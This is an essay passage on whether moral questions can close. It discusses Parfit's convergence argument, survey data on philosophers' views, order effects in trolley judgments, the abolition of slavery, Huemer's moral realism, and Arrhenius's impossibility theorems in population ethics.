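Suppose the tide is rising around one person on one rock and five on another, and a rescuer can reach only one rock. If everyone accepted the principle "save the larger group", the person on her own would die. Parfit thinks she could still rationally choose this principle, because it would save so many lives across all the cases it covers. The five could not rationally choose "save the smaller group", because they have both personal and impartial reasons to oppose it, so only the first principle is acceptable to all six.

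Step 4 is the reply to Sidgwick. Parfit has to claim that the person on her own has strong enough reasons to accept her death, although she would not be irrational to prefer a principle that saved her. An egoist would deny this. The contractualist part of the argument also depends on a change that contractualists might resist. Scanlon allowed people to object to a principle only on their own behalf, which prevents small benefits to millions from adding up to outweigh a terrible harm to one person. Parfit argued that Scanlon should drop this restriction.

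Critics have attacked the argument at several points. Susan Wolf, in a commentary published in Parfit's book, argued that the three traditions each capture something valuable, and that we have no reason to expect or want a single principle underneath them. She also doubted that everyone would have to choose the best principles in Parfit's sense, since a person might rationally prefer a principle that protects people from being used without their consent, even if it saved fewer lives. If she is right about this, step 5 is false.

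Schroeder accepts that the convergence might be important but denies that it shows there was no deep disagreement. Parfit's argument depends on his own views about reasons and rationality, which he doesn't defend on Kantian or consequentialist grounds. A Kantian who rejects those views learns only that, on assumptions she doesn't accept, a principle she doesn't hold is equivalent to rule consequentialism. Sidgwick had aimed for a stronger result, which is partly why he concluded that he had failed.

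McNaughton and Rawling doubt that the agreement is evidence that the theories are correct, because Parfit had to modify them to produce it. Suppose two theories developed separately would agree half the time if both were near the truth, and one time in twenty if they were not. Agreement would then multiply the odds that they are near the truth by ten. But if somebody revises them until they agree, they will agree either way and the odds stay the same. McNaughton and Rawling also doubt that even the revised theories fully coincide. Times Higher Education's *On What Matters, Volumes I and II* notes that Parfit himself allowed that the three parts might sometimes conflict, but took this to show only that they needed more revision. The review adds that the phrase "things would go best" conceals many disputes about what is good.

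Parfit's Triple Theory also leaves out two of the main competitors, act consequentialism and virtue ethics, so even complete success would have united only some of the parties. Act consequentialists reject rule consequentialism for the reason Smart gave, and virtue ethics was the most popular single answer in the 2020 survey.

Peter Singer, a leading utilitarian, called Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* the most significant work in ethics since Sidgwick's. First Things' *Philip Kitcher reviews Derek Parfit’s On What Matters in the New Republic* (2012) quotes a harsher judgment, that it was a "grand and dedicated attempt to elaborate a fundamentally misguided perspective". Hundreds of philosophers had commented on drafts over more than a decade. Nine years after publication, about 15 percent of philosophers in the survey endorsed some combination of the three standard theories, and it is unclear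 how many of them had Parfit's in mind. This is fairly strong evidence that one brilliant argument cannot close the question. It is weaker evidence that a long process of reflection cannot, because nine years is a short time and philosophers rarely change their minds.

### Agreement about the trolley

Philosophers with different theories often agree about what to do in a particular case. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. The table gives the 2020 survey results for these and two other questions. The last column again shows the chance that two respondents gave the same answer, which was only 0.15 for the question about the general theory of right action.

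| Question | Accept or lean toward (percent) | Chance that two respondents match |
|---|---|---|
| Would you enter a machine that gave you any experiences you liked? | No 76.9; yes 13.3 | 0.61 |
| Trolley problem | Switch 63.4; don't switch 13.3 | 0.42 |
| Footbridge case | Don't push 56.0; push 22.0 | 0.36 |
| Is it permissible to eat meat and other animal products? | Both 48.0; other products only 26.5; neither 18.4 | 0.33 |

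Only 30.6 percent of philosophers endorsed consequentialism, even counting those who combined it with another theory. So at least half of those who would switch the trolley were not consequentialists and reached the consequentialist answer for other reasons.

This kind of agreement helps a society that must act before its philosophers have finished. But none of these verdicts is settled, and about one in five respondents gave no listed answer to either trolley question. Many philosophers would switch the trolley but not push the man, although both acts kill one person to save five. Deontologists often explain the difference by the *doctrine of double effect*, which says it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Pushing the man uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas the death of the man on the side track is a side effect of diverting it.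 Act utilitarians usually conclude that one of these reactions is a mistake. So agreement on the two verdicts doesn't settle what people should do in a new case that resembles both.

### Whether experts' verdicts are stable

Verdicts about cases are the main evidence in moral philosophy, so the theories can be no more secure than the verdicts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which philosophers read two cases changes their answers. They compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Some first read a case like the trolley problem ("Switch"), and others first read one like the footbridge case ("Push").

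*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a second experiment with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. They were recruited from departments that had not been contacted for the first experiment. The second experiment added a case called "Drop", in which the agent opens a trapdoor under the victim without touching him. The table shows how many people gave both acts the same rating.

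| Experiment and group | Switch first (percent) | Push or Drop first (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, philosophers | 54 | 73 |
| 2012, philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50 | 75 |
| 2012, other academics | 55 | 71 |
| 2012, people outside universities | 53 | 68 |
| 2015, all participants, Switch and Push | 24 | 45 |
| 2015, all participants, Switch and Drop | 46 | 70 |
| 2015, professors specialising in ethics | 26 | 56 |
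| 2015, all other philosophers | 42 | 52 |

The order of the cases mostly affected ratings of Switch. In 2015, people who read it first gave it an average rating of 3.2, on the good side of the neutral point of 4, and those who read it second gave it 4.2. People who had just condemned pushing the man tended to judge switching by the same standard, but those who read Switch first did not go on to approve of pushing. In 2012, the difference between the two orders was 19 percentage points among philosophers, so at least about a fifth of them would have treated the cases differently if they had read them in the other order, though the rest may have had stable views.

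The 2015 experiment also asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the other participants, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, and those who said they already had a stable opinion about it, were affected as much as other philosophers. Ethics specialists seemed to be affected more, but that difference could be due to chance.

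The same participants also chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone, so the expected number of survivors was 200 either way. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the question described the outcomes as deaths, and 32 percent did when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 percent.

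There is less evidence that the order of cases changes people's general principles. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), the experimenters asked participants about the doctrine of double effect after they had read all the cases. Among philosophers, 62 percent of those who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had read Push first. When the experimenters also ordered a second pair of cases to sway opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. But in 2015 the order made no clear difference, with 59 percent of philosophers endorsing the doctrine after one order and 62 percent after the other.

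That failure matters because the final question is the best test of a considered view. Someone who rates Switch before seeing Push may learn something from Push and reasonably want to change the first rating. By the final question, everyone has seen both cases, so the order should no longer matter. On the present evidence, the order of cases clearly changes philosophers' verdicts, but it may or may not change the principles they draw from them.

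No independent group appears to have repeated the order experiment with professional philosophers. The closest later test, in Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), gave moral philosophers and laypeople five cases in a fixed order and varied only the wording. In one case, a man could make a noise that would draw a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman. Laypeople were less willing to approve of making the noise when the question mentioned the fisherman's death instead of the swimmers' survival, but philosophers showed no significant change. Across all five cases, however, the wording affected both groups, and philosophers were clearly influenced by whether outcomes were described as deaths or survivors. Their training seems to protect them from some effects, but Horvath and Wiegmann say that nobody could predict from the armchair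 which ones.

In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends philosophers' use of such cases. He argues that people show skill with thought experiments when they consider a case alongside related cases and theories, so a questionnaire about isolated cases tests that skill poorly. Philosophers who write about trolleys do compare dozens of variants over many years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves would not expect the order in which cases are presented to sway someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the problem, but they have found no level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

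Ninety-eight seconds is a very poor model of reflection that lasts for decades. The stronger evidence against relying on experts is that many of the philosophers had years of earlier thought behind them, yet their answers shifted as much as everyone else's. An AI system could help with this particular weakness by presenting the cases in every order and showing people where their answers change. They would then know which of their verdicts are unstable, but not which answer is right. A system that chose a single order could influence the result without making a false statement. If AI systems present the arguments and people do the judging, as MacAskill suggests, whoever controls the presentation has some control over the verdict. In the 2012 experiment, the order of the cases alone determined whether a majority of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect.

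## Slavery as a moral question that closed

Some moral verdicts are much firmer than philosophers' answers about trolleys. Almost everyone now thinks it is wrong to own another person, and the agreement is wide enough for the question to count as settled. In a Revolution 250 Podcast episode with the historian Christopher L. Brown, a speaker describes an "anti-slavery consensus" so complete that nobody anywhere argues that slavery is a good thing. This is a slight exaggeration, since the Islamic State group published a defence of enslaving Yazidi women in 2014. The 2020 PhilPapers survey did not include the question, as we would expect from the selection effect.

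### Aristotle's defence and his opponents

Slavery had able defenders for most of recorded history. Aristotle argued in the first book of his *Politics* that some slavery does not violate nature.

1. In anything made up of parts, one part rules and another obeys, as the soul rules the body.
2. When one party is as far below another as the body is below the soul, it is better for the lower party to be ruled.
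3. Some people are in this position. They can follow reasoning but do not possess reason themselves, and bodily work is the best they can do.
4. These people are therefore slaves by nature, and slavery is both good for them and right.

Aristotle was replying to real opponents, some of whom held that slavery is unjust because only law, and not nature, makes one person a slave and another free. Many jurists detested the idea that a captive should belong to whoever had the strength to seize him, and Aristotle reported that even philosophers disagreed about this. He conceded that war could enslave people who did not deserve it, and that nature often put a free man's soul in a slave's body. So even if his argument were sound, it would not justify enslaving whichever people an army happened to capture.

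Defenders of slavery used Aristotle's argument that some people are slaves by nature for more than two thousand years. In 1550 the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used it in a debate with the friar Bartolomé de las Casas to justify conquering the peoples of the Americas. Others relied on scripture. In Exodus, a master who beats a slave goes unpunished if the slave gets up after a day or two. As late as 1837 the American senator John C. Calhoun called slavery "a positive good".

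### How the defence collapsed

Philosophers turned against slavery in the eighteenth century. Montesquieu ridiculed the usual justifications in 1748. In 1762 Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacked the claim that a victor may enslave captives in return for sparing their lives. He argued that nobody has a right to kill enemies who have surrendered, so sparing them gives the victor no right to enslave them. But writers in the same period developed theories that people of African descent were fit to be slaves, which gave Aristotle's third step a racial form.

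The law changed slowly and in pieces. As Burton describes in an essay on debates over abolition, Lord Mansfield ruled in England that no law allowed James Somerset's master, who had brought him there as a slave, to hold him. Many people wrongly concluded that the ruling had abolished slavery, which continued to flourish in the West Indies. An essay on abolition in The New York Review of Books lists later steps. Quakers in Philadelphia led the founding of the world's first antislavery society in 1775, and Vermont became the first place in the New World to outlaw slavery in 1777. Britain ended its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to free most of the slaves in its empire in 1833. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, and Brazil, the last country in the New World to do so, followed in 1888. In 1981, Mauritania became the last country in the world to abolish slavery. People still hold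 others in slavery illegally, but no government openly defends the practice.

Philosophers had disagreed about slavery for about 2,100 years when the Quakers founded their antislavery society, and 113 years later slavery was illegal throughout the New World. The earlier toy calculation fits this history badly because it gave a question the same chance of closing in every century. The chance seems to have been close to zero for a very long time and then to have risen sharply, so the length of the dispute was a poor guide to how soon the question would close. The important question for a forecaster is therefore what changed in the eighteenth century.

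### What persuaded people to abolish it

New arguments were only a small part of what closed the question. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Honor Code* (2010) examines the ends of duelling, Chinese footbinding and Atlantic slavery. According to Kirkus Reviews, he found that the arguments against all three were already well known, and that changing ideas of honour and respect ended them. The Independent's review, *The Honour Code*, gives duelling as the clearest example. The church had long considered it immoral, Enlightenment philosophers considered it irrational and states across Europe had banned it, but gentlemen went on duelling.

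According to Barnes & Noble's review of *The Honor Code*, Appiah's explanation for abolition is that British workers came to feel that slavery dishonoured labour in general, and so disrespected them as well as slaves. This would explain why people who had no slaves and gained nothing from abolition campaigned for it. But a critical review in The New York Review of Books points out that ridicule, though it helped to discredit footbinding, is almost unthinkable as a weapon against slavery. Honour also explains little about Haiti, where slaves freed themselves, or the United States, where an army freed most of them. Nor does it explain why British workers began to feel dishonoured when they did.

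Religious groups did much of the organising. Quakers set up the first British abolitionist group in 1783, and evangelical Christians led the campaign in Parliament. But religious people were on both sides, and even the best-known abolitionist's position fell well short of the modern view. Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* notes that William Wilberforce, who championed the 1807 law against the trade, wrote in the same year that slavery itself should continue for a while, because he thought the slaves were not yet capable of enjoying freedom. A writer interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* thinks that evangelical religion and Enlightenment ideas deepened an existing bias against slavery. The campaigners attacked the trade by drawing attention to what everybody knew but did not want to think about, rather than by supplying a new premise.

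Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain. In 1791 they rose in the French colony that became Haiti and defeated the armies sent against them. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 came less than two years before Parliament passed its emancipation law. In the United States, about 620,000 people died in the Civil War. Abraham Lincoln fought it to preserve the union and freed slaves partly to weaken the South.

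Economic explanations are the most disputed. According to The New York Review of Books, New World slavery was productive and profitable, and abolition generally went against economic self-interest. This contradicts the simplest explanation, that slave owners gave up slavery because industry had made it unprofitable. The historian Seymour Drescher called Britain's decision to end its slave trade "econocide". Parliament also paid slave owners 20 million pounds in compensation, which it would not have needed to do if their property had become worthless.

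Economic change could still have mattered by showing that a society could prosper without slaves. For most of history, people thought slavery was unavoidable, like poverty. Once large economies ran on wages, anyone could see that it wasn't, and an old moral objection became a practical proposal. Aristotle partly anticipated this when he wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. This explanation fits Drescher's evidence, because a practice can be profitable and still be dispensable. Self-interest could also help the moral case. Several North American colonies tried to stop importing slaves before the revolution, mainly because they wanted to control who settled there and their slave populations were already growing without imports.

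Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that evolution left humans with a flexible capacity for morality. People tend to restrict their concern to their own group when they see signs of disease, attack or scarcity, and can extend it to outsiders when they feel safe. On their account, arguments for including outsiders have a chance only where institutions have made life fairly secure. This doesn't explain why abolition happened in one decade and not another, but it fits the evidence that the same arguments failed for centuries and then succeeded. It also implies that people could become less inclusive again if they felt threatened, or if leaders persuaded them that they were.

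No single cause can explain the end of slavery, which came by revolt in Haiti, by legislation in Britain and Brazil, and by war in the United States. Moral argument was probably necessary, because people had to believe slavery was wrong before they would accept the sacrifices needed to end it. But the arguments had been available since Aristotle's time, and slaveholders could always reject the premise that all people matter equally. A successful revolt, or a neighbouring country that had grown rich on free labour, was much harder to deny.

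### Huemer's argument from liberal convergence

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks these causes leave something unexplained. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that the best explanation of abolition is that slavery really was unjust. He is responding to the view that emotion, culture and evolution produce all our moral beliefs, so that even if moral truths exist, we cannot know them.

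His evidence is a broad change in values. Over the centuries, people have become more hostile to slavery, war, murder, torture, execution, racial segregation and colonial rule, and more favourable to democracy and votes for women. For example, the murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. He calls this change *liberal*, meaning that it favours moral equality, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Genes cannot have changed fast enough to produce it, since American segregation laws ended within a generation. Culture changes faster, but saying that our culture changed only restates what needs explaining. If each issue and each country had a separate explanation, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they all changed in the same direction.

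Huemer explains the trend by supposing that people have a weak ability to recognise moral truths, as they can recognise mathematical ones. Bias usually overwhelms this ability, but some people are a little less biased than their neighbours. They notice an error and argue against it, and they tend to be influential because reflective people often become writers or leaders. The next generation can then notice a further error. John Locke, for instance, defended religious toleration but excluded atheists from it, and later reformers included them. On this account, slavery's injustice explains its abolition because less biased people recognised the injustice and argued against it.

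1. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people were likely to come to regard it as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people were likely to abolish slavery.

This would be very good news for deferred reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill warned that people who reflect for long enough might drift apart like random walkers, but Huemer argues that moral history has not been a random walk. If he is right, something has been drawing societies toward similar moral views, and AI systems less biased than humans might speed up that convergence.

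Anti-realists have a good reply to the charge of coincidence: the trends were never independent. Opponents of slavery and of racism were often the same people, and campaigners for women's rights borrowed arguments and tactics from campaigners for racial equality. Countries also influenced one another through trade, force and negotiation, as when the United Nations adopted its Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. As a rough illustration, if each of Huemer's nine issues had been equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, the chance of all nine moving in the liberal direction would be 1 in 512. If they formed three independent groups whose members always moved together, the chance would be 1 in 8.

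The trends may also share a cause. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) sets out the view that wealth mostly produces liberal values, just as it produces roads and televisions. Huemer considers a version in which genes make people liberal when they are secure. He objects that the rich aristocrats of the past were not liberal, and that humans had lived in poor societies for too long for evolution to prepare them for rich ones. Buchanan and Powell's account partly avoids the second objection, because the level of threat could vary widely even among poor societies. Wealth could also make people more liberal without any special gene, since people who trade and work with strangers have practical reasons to treat them decently.

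Reasoning still has a role on the anti-realist account. If someone respects the rights of her own group and finds no relevant difference between its members and outsiders, she feels pressure to treat them alike. This requires only a wish to be consistent, not insight into independent moral facts. But she could also become consistent by respecting fewer people, so consistency alone does not determine whether she extends rights to outsiders.

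The ancient opponents of slavery are the hardest evidence for Huemer to explain. He says that reformers usually move only a small distance from the values of their time, which is why progress takes centuries. Yet the people whom Aristotle answered had already concluded that slavery was unjust, and no movement to abolish it formed for another two thousand years. Recognising the truth, if that is what they did, was clearly not enough to start one. Huemer also wrote that democracy seemed poised to take over the globe, but in 2025 the V-Dem institute, which rates political systems, counted more autocracies than democracies for the first time in decades. One reversal does not refute a centuries-long trend, but it is harder to explain if moral beliefs reliably improve than if they depend on changing conditions.

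The abolition of slavery is therefore good evidence that a moral question can close, but only weak evidence that moral truths explain why it closed. Realists and anti-realists can accept all the historical causes above and still disagree about whether those causes helped people see a moral truth.

### Whether the closure will last

In a 2026 discussion on the blog Leiter Reports, the philosopher David Wallace gave the rejection of chattel slavery as a possible example of irreversible moral progress. Daniel Kaufman, whose attack on philosophers' enthusiasm for AI had started the discussion, disagreed. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, he warned that recent politics in several major industrialised countries shows how quickly a moral consensus can flip. If this one did, he said, people could still call slavery wrong, but they would only be labelling other people.

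He is right that agreement can be lost. Nazi Germany forced millions of people to work for it in the 1940s, long after abolition had seemed permanent in Europe. If Buchanan and Powell are right, a consensus that depends on security lasts only as long as the security does. But a question can be closed now even if it might reopen later, and this one has stayed closed through two world wars and several economic crises. The possibility of reversal matters more to people who plan a long reflection, because after settling each question they would also have to preserve the conditions in which people had agreed.

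### Whether people answered the question or only decided it

Kaufman also denied that philosophers deserve the credit for ending slavery. On this view, society settled the question and philosophers followed. By one count, philosophers published only one paper even loosely about racial segregation in the seventy years before the United States Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, and that paper offered a limited defence of segregation. They published about two dozen in the seventy years afterward, all strongly opposed to it.

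It mattered little that physicists rather than philosophers closed the question about atoms, because people reflecting on values can use physics. The equivalent reply is weaker for slavery. Nobody who proposes a long reflection wants it to include a civil war, and a plan to keep society stable while people think would probably suppress some of the conflict that ended slavery.

A more radical doubt is whether anyone answered the question at all. Governments and courts have to decide what to do even if philosophers haven't finished, and once they have decided, philosophers supply reasons that make the result seem obvious. The definition of death is an example. Ventilators could keep a body breathing indefinitely, and surgeons who wanted to transplant organs needed to know when a patient was dead. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed counting people as dead once their brains had permanently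 stopped functioning, and legislators adopted versions of this proposal. Doctors could then act, although some philosophers still dispute the definition.

Slavery differs from this case because its defenders relied on a claim that turned out to be false. Aristotle's third step is that some people cannot reason for themselves. Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in 1838 and became one of the best-known writers and speakers in America, and people who had met him found it much harder to believe that slaves lacked reason. Anyone who accepts Aristotle's other steps but corrects this one must conclude that nobody is a slave by nature. So people partly answered the question, and AI assistants could help expose other moral views that rest on factual errors. The rest of the case against slavery depends on the premise that everyone's interests matter, which nobody can check in the same way. It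 is hard to tell whether people discovered that this premise is true or decided to adopt it, though almost everyone is now glad to have inherited it.

An official decision is not enough to close a moral question. The US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973, and Americans were still arguing about it when the court withdrew the right in 2022. The abolition of slavery lasted partly because slaveholders lost their power and livelihood, whereas opponents of abortion kept their churches, votes and reasons for objecting.

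### Abortion and eating animals

The 2020 PhilPapers survey included two applied questions that the public still debates. On first-trimester abortion, 81.7 percent of respondents thought it permissible and 13.1 percent did not. On eating meat, 48 percent accepted it and about 45 percent chose vegetarianism or veganism. The chance that two respondents gave the same answer was 0.68 for abortion, about twice the chance for eating animals.

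Philosophers are close to settling the question of abortion, but their agreement did not prevent the court's reversal, so agreement among people who study a question does not ensure that the public agrees. The question of slavery closed among both philosophers and the public. The disagreement about animals looks more like the debate about slavery before abolition, when able people defended both sides and most of society depended on the practice. The survey found a modest link between veganism and youth, which is some reason to think that opinion is moving.

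Several things that helped end slavery are missing in the case of animals. Animals cannot revolt, publish their own stories or shame anyone into treating them as equals. Meat also has no substitute that most people regard as equally good, whereas abolitionists could point to wage labour. If the history of slavery is a guide, a cheap and convincing substitute would do more to settle the question than another argument for vegetarianism. A critic could object that slavery is only one case, and that people may conclude that animals matter less than humans. The prediction can at least be tested, because if it is right, opinion should shift fastest where substitutes become common.

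Slavery also shows that philosophers can agree on a moral verdict without first agreeing on a moral theory. Consequentialists condemn slavery for the misery it causes, Kantians because it treats people as mere tools, and virtue ethicists because it is cruel and unjust. Philosophers now test theories against the verdict. Critics of utilitarianism say that it would permit slavery if the total benefit were large enough. R. M. Hare replied in 1979 with an imaginary island where slaves lived better than their free neighbours, and argued that real slavery would practically never be like that. He defended utilitarianism by maintaining that it agreed with the verdict, and he did not consider giving up the verdict to save the theory.

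So it would not be strange if reflection settled most practical questions but no general theories. AI assistants might help by finding false factual premises and by pointing out where people treat similar cases differently. They might help more by inventing alternatives to harmful practices, as wage labour was to slavery. But people learn less about whether a practice was wrong when they give it up because it has become easy to do without than when giving it up means a sacrifice. Britain's payment to slave owners is therefore one reason to take its judgment against slavery seriously.

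## Population ethics since 1984

Population ethics asks how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, such as a small, very happy population and a much larger, less happy one. Whose interests are at stake is therefore less clear than it was in debates about slavery. Governments face this question because policies on climate or child support affect how many people are born. Sidgwick noticed in 1874 that maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness can require different population sizes. But few philosophers worked on the subject until Derek Parfit devoted the last part of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to it.

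Population ethics is a useful test of the argument from philosophy's record. The field is about four decades old, whereas most of Russell's problems were already centuries old when he wrote about them. Its researchers use mathematics, and few people had taken sides before it began.

### The mere addition paradox

Suppose we can measure how well a whole life goes, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Parfit compared populations like these three.

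| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| A+ | 10 billion people at 80 and 10 billion at 20 | 1,000 billion | 50 |
| B | 20 billion people at 55 | 1,100 billion | 55 |

A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off, and 10 billion extra people whose lives are worth living. We can suppose the two groups live on separate continents and never learn of each other, so that nobody treats the extra people unfairly. It is hard to see how adding them could make things worse. B has higher total and average wellbeing than A+, and perfect equality, so it seems better. If A+ is at least as good as A, and B is better than A+, then B is better than A.

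Many people could accept that. But the same reasoning applies to B. If we add 20 billion people at a quarter of B's welfare and then level everyone in the same way, we get 40 billion people at about 38. Each round is supposed to be an improvement. It doubles the population and multiplies welfare by 11/16, so after k rounds there are 10 × 2ᵏ billion people at 80 × (11/16)ᵏ. After twelve rounds there are about 41 trillion people at about 0.9.

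Parfit called this result the *Repugnant Conclusion*. For any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living". Total utilitarians reach it in one step, since any population of more than 800 billion people at welfare level 1 has more total welfare than A. The paradox is more troubling because it leads people who reject total utilitarianism to the same conclusion.

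Parfit claimed only that A+ is not worse than A, which is weaker than claiming that it is at least as good. Two things may be impossible to rank, as perhaps a great poet and a great composer are. If A and A+ are like this, B can be better than A+ without being better than A, and the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion fails. Late in his career, Parfit hoped that this kind of imprecision might help people avoid that conclusion.

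### Arrhenius's theorems

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has spent much of his career showing that no theory can escape the paradox and still satisfy all our intuitions. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), he proved that any theory that ranks populations by welfare and meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive consequences. He later proved similar results from weaker assumptions. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives short proofs of six of these theorems. The second, which has three conditions, is the easiest to follow.

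- *Egalitarian Dominance*: if two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with higher welfare is better.
- *Dominance Addition*: making everyone better off and also adding people whose lives are worth living gives a result at least as good as the original.
- *Inequality Aversion*: suppose one group is better off than another. If the worse-off group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to be at the same level somewhere in between, even if that level is close to the lower one.

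Starting from population A, the proof takes three steps.

1. Raise the 10 billion people from 80 to 81 and add a very large group at 1. By Dominance Addition, this is at least as good as A.
2. Bring everyone to 2. By Inequality Aversion, this is at least as good again, provided the added group is large enough.
3. Raise everyone to 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is better.

So some huge population at 3 is better than 10 billion people at 80, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. How large the added group must be depends on how much weight the losses of the better-off deserve. If we add up welfare, the 10 billion lose 79 each in the second step, and 790 billion people must gain 1 each to make up for it. If the losses of the better-off mattered a hundred times as much, it would take 79 trillion. Inequality Aversion is false only if no number of people would be enough.

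Some philosophers respond by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore replaced the requirement to avoid it with one he thought almost nobody could give up. The new requirement rules out the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, that a population of excellent lives can be worse than one with any number of terrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living. Total utilitarians must accept this conclusion too. If 10 billion people have lives at −80 and 1,700 billion have lives at 1, the total is 900 billion, more than A's. The 2011 theorem has five conditions.

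| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | A perfectly equal population is better than one of the same size in which everyone is worse off |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for a slight loss to one person |
| Non-Elitism | Raising enough worse-off people almost to a better-off person's level can make up for a slight loss to that person |
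| Weak Non-Sadism | For some number of terrible lives, adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding those terrible ones |
| Weak Quality Addition | Whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives and any number of barely good ones |

The idea of the proof is to begin with a mixture of excellent and barely good lives and make a series of exchanges.

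1. Make a few of the barely good lives terrible and, in return, make many more of them excellent. Repeated use of General Non-Extreme Priority allows this.
2. Replace the terrible lives with a vast number of barely good ones, as Weak Non-Sadism allows.
3. Bring the excellent lives down almost to the level of the vast group while raising that group a little. Non-Elitism allows this if the group is large enough.
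4. Improve everyone's life slightly, which is better by Egalitarian Dominance.

Only barely good lives remain, and the result is better than the starting mixture. So adding excellent lives to a population can be worse than adding enough barely good ones. Another exchange like the first then puts terrible lives back in, which contradicts Weak Quality Addition.

In a 2016 note, five years after Arrhenius's chapter, Thomas found a mistake in the last part of this argument. Arrhenius let the terrible lives in Weak Quality Addition vary with who else exists, but the proof works only if they are the same for every background population. The corrected theorem needs a slightly stronger condition, but Thomas thinks this makes little difference to how repugnant the result is.

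### What each school gives up

Each response to the theorems gives up at least one attractive assumption.

| Response | What it gives up | Awkward result |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | The ban on the Repugnant and Very Repugnant Conclusions | Enough barely good lives can make up for any amount of suffering |
| Average utilitarianism | Dominance Addition and Weak Non-Sadism | Adding miserable lives can be better than adding good ones |
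| Critical-level views, on which a life adds value only if it is above some positive level | Dominance Addition and Weak Non-Sadism | Adding a life worth living can make things worse |
| Views on which no number of barely good lives can match an excellent one | Inequality Aversion and Non-Elitism | At some point, a tiny loss to one person outweighs any number of gains to worse-off people |
| Views on which happiness cannot make up for other people's suffering | General Non-Extreme Priority | Making one miserable life slightly worse outweighs any improvement to lives that are already good |
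| Views on which "at least as good as" is not transitive | The assumption that rankings form a chain | B can be better than A+, and A+ as good as A, without B being better than A |

Average utilitarianism avoids the original Repugnant Conclusion but has another serious problem. Adding 1 billion people at −10 to population A lowers the average to about 72, while adding 10 billion people at 20 lowers it to 50, so an average utilitarian must prefer to add the people whose lives are not worth living. A critical-level theorist can face the same problem. With a critical level of 30, one life at −10 counts as −40 and two lives at 5 count as −50, so the theory prefers adding the one life at −10.

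Many people's first reaction is that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad, because nobody would have missed out if that person had never existed. This *person-affecting* view also has trouble with chains of comparisons. If adding Ann at welfare level 20 is exactly as good as not adding her, and so is adding her at level 50, the two additions should be equally good. But Ann is better off at 50. Defenders have to deny either that the comparisons can be chained in this way or that "neither good nor bad" means "exactly as good as not adding her".

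The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued on other grounds that "better than" may not be transitive. Arrhenius replies that giving up transitivity does not remove the problem, because he can restate the theorems in terms of what people ought to choose. The result is then a situation in which every available choice is wrong, instead of a contradictory ranking.

A more technical escape is to deny that a finite number of slight losses could turn an excellent life into a terrible one. Without this assumption, the proofs of four of Arrhenius's six theorems fail, and Inequality Aversion loses much of its appeal in the other two. But the losses can be very small. Thomas compares the size of one to the welfare a person gains from eating a gram of chocolate. Anyone who denies the assumption has to believe that there is a gap somewhere between an excellent life and a terrible one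 that no finite number of such losses can cross.

*Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* overstates the agreement when it says that everyone seems to agree that a reasonable moral theory must fulfil conditions like these. The philosopher Simon Knutsson denies that population ethics is exceptionally difficult and thinks it has satisfactory answers. He points out that people who find no answer satisfactory often assume that one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering, an assumption he does not share.

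### What the proof closes and what it leaves open

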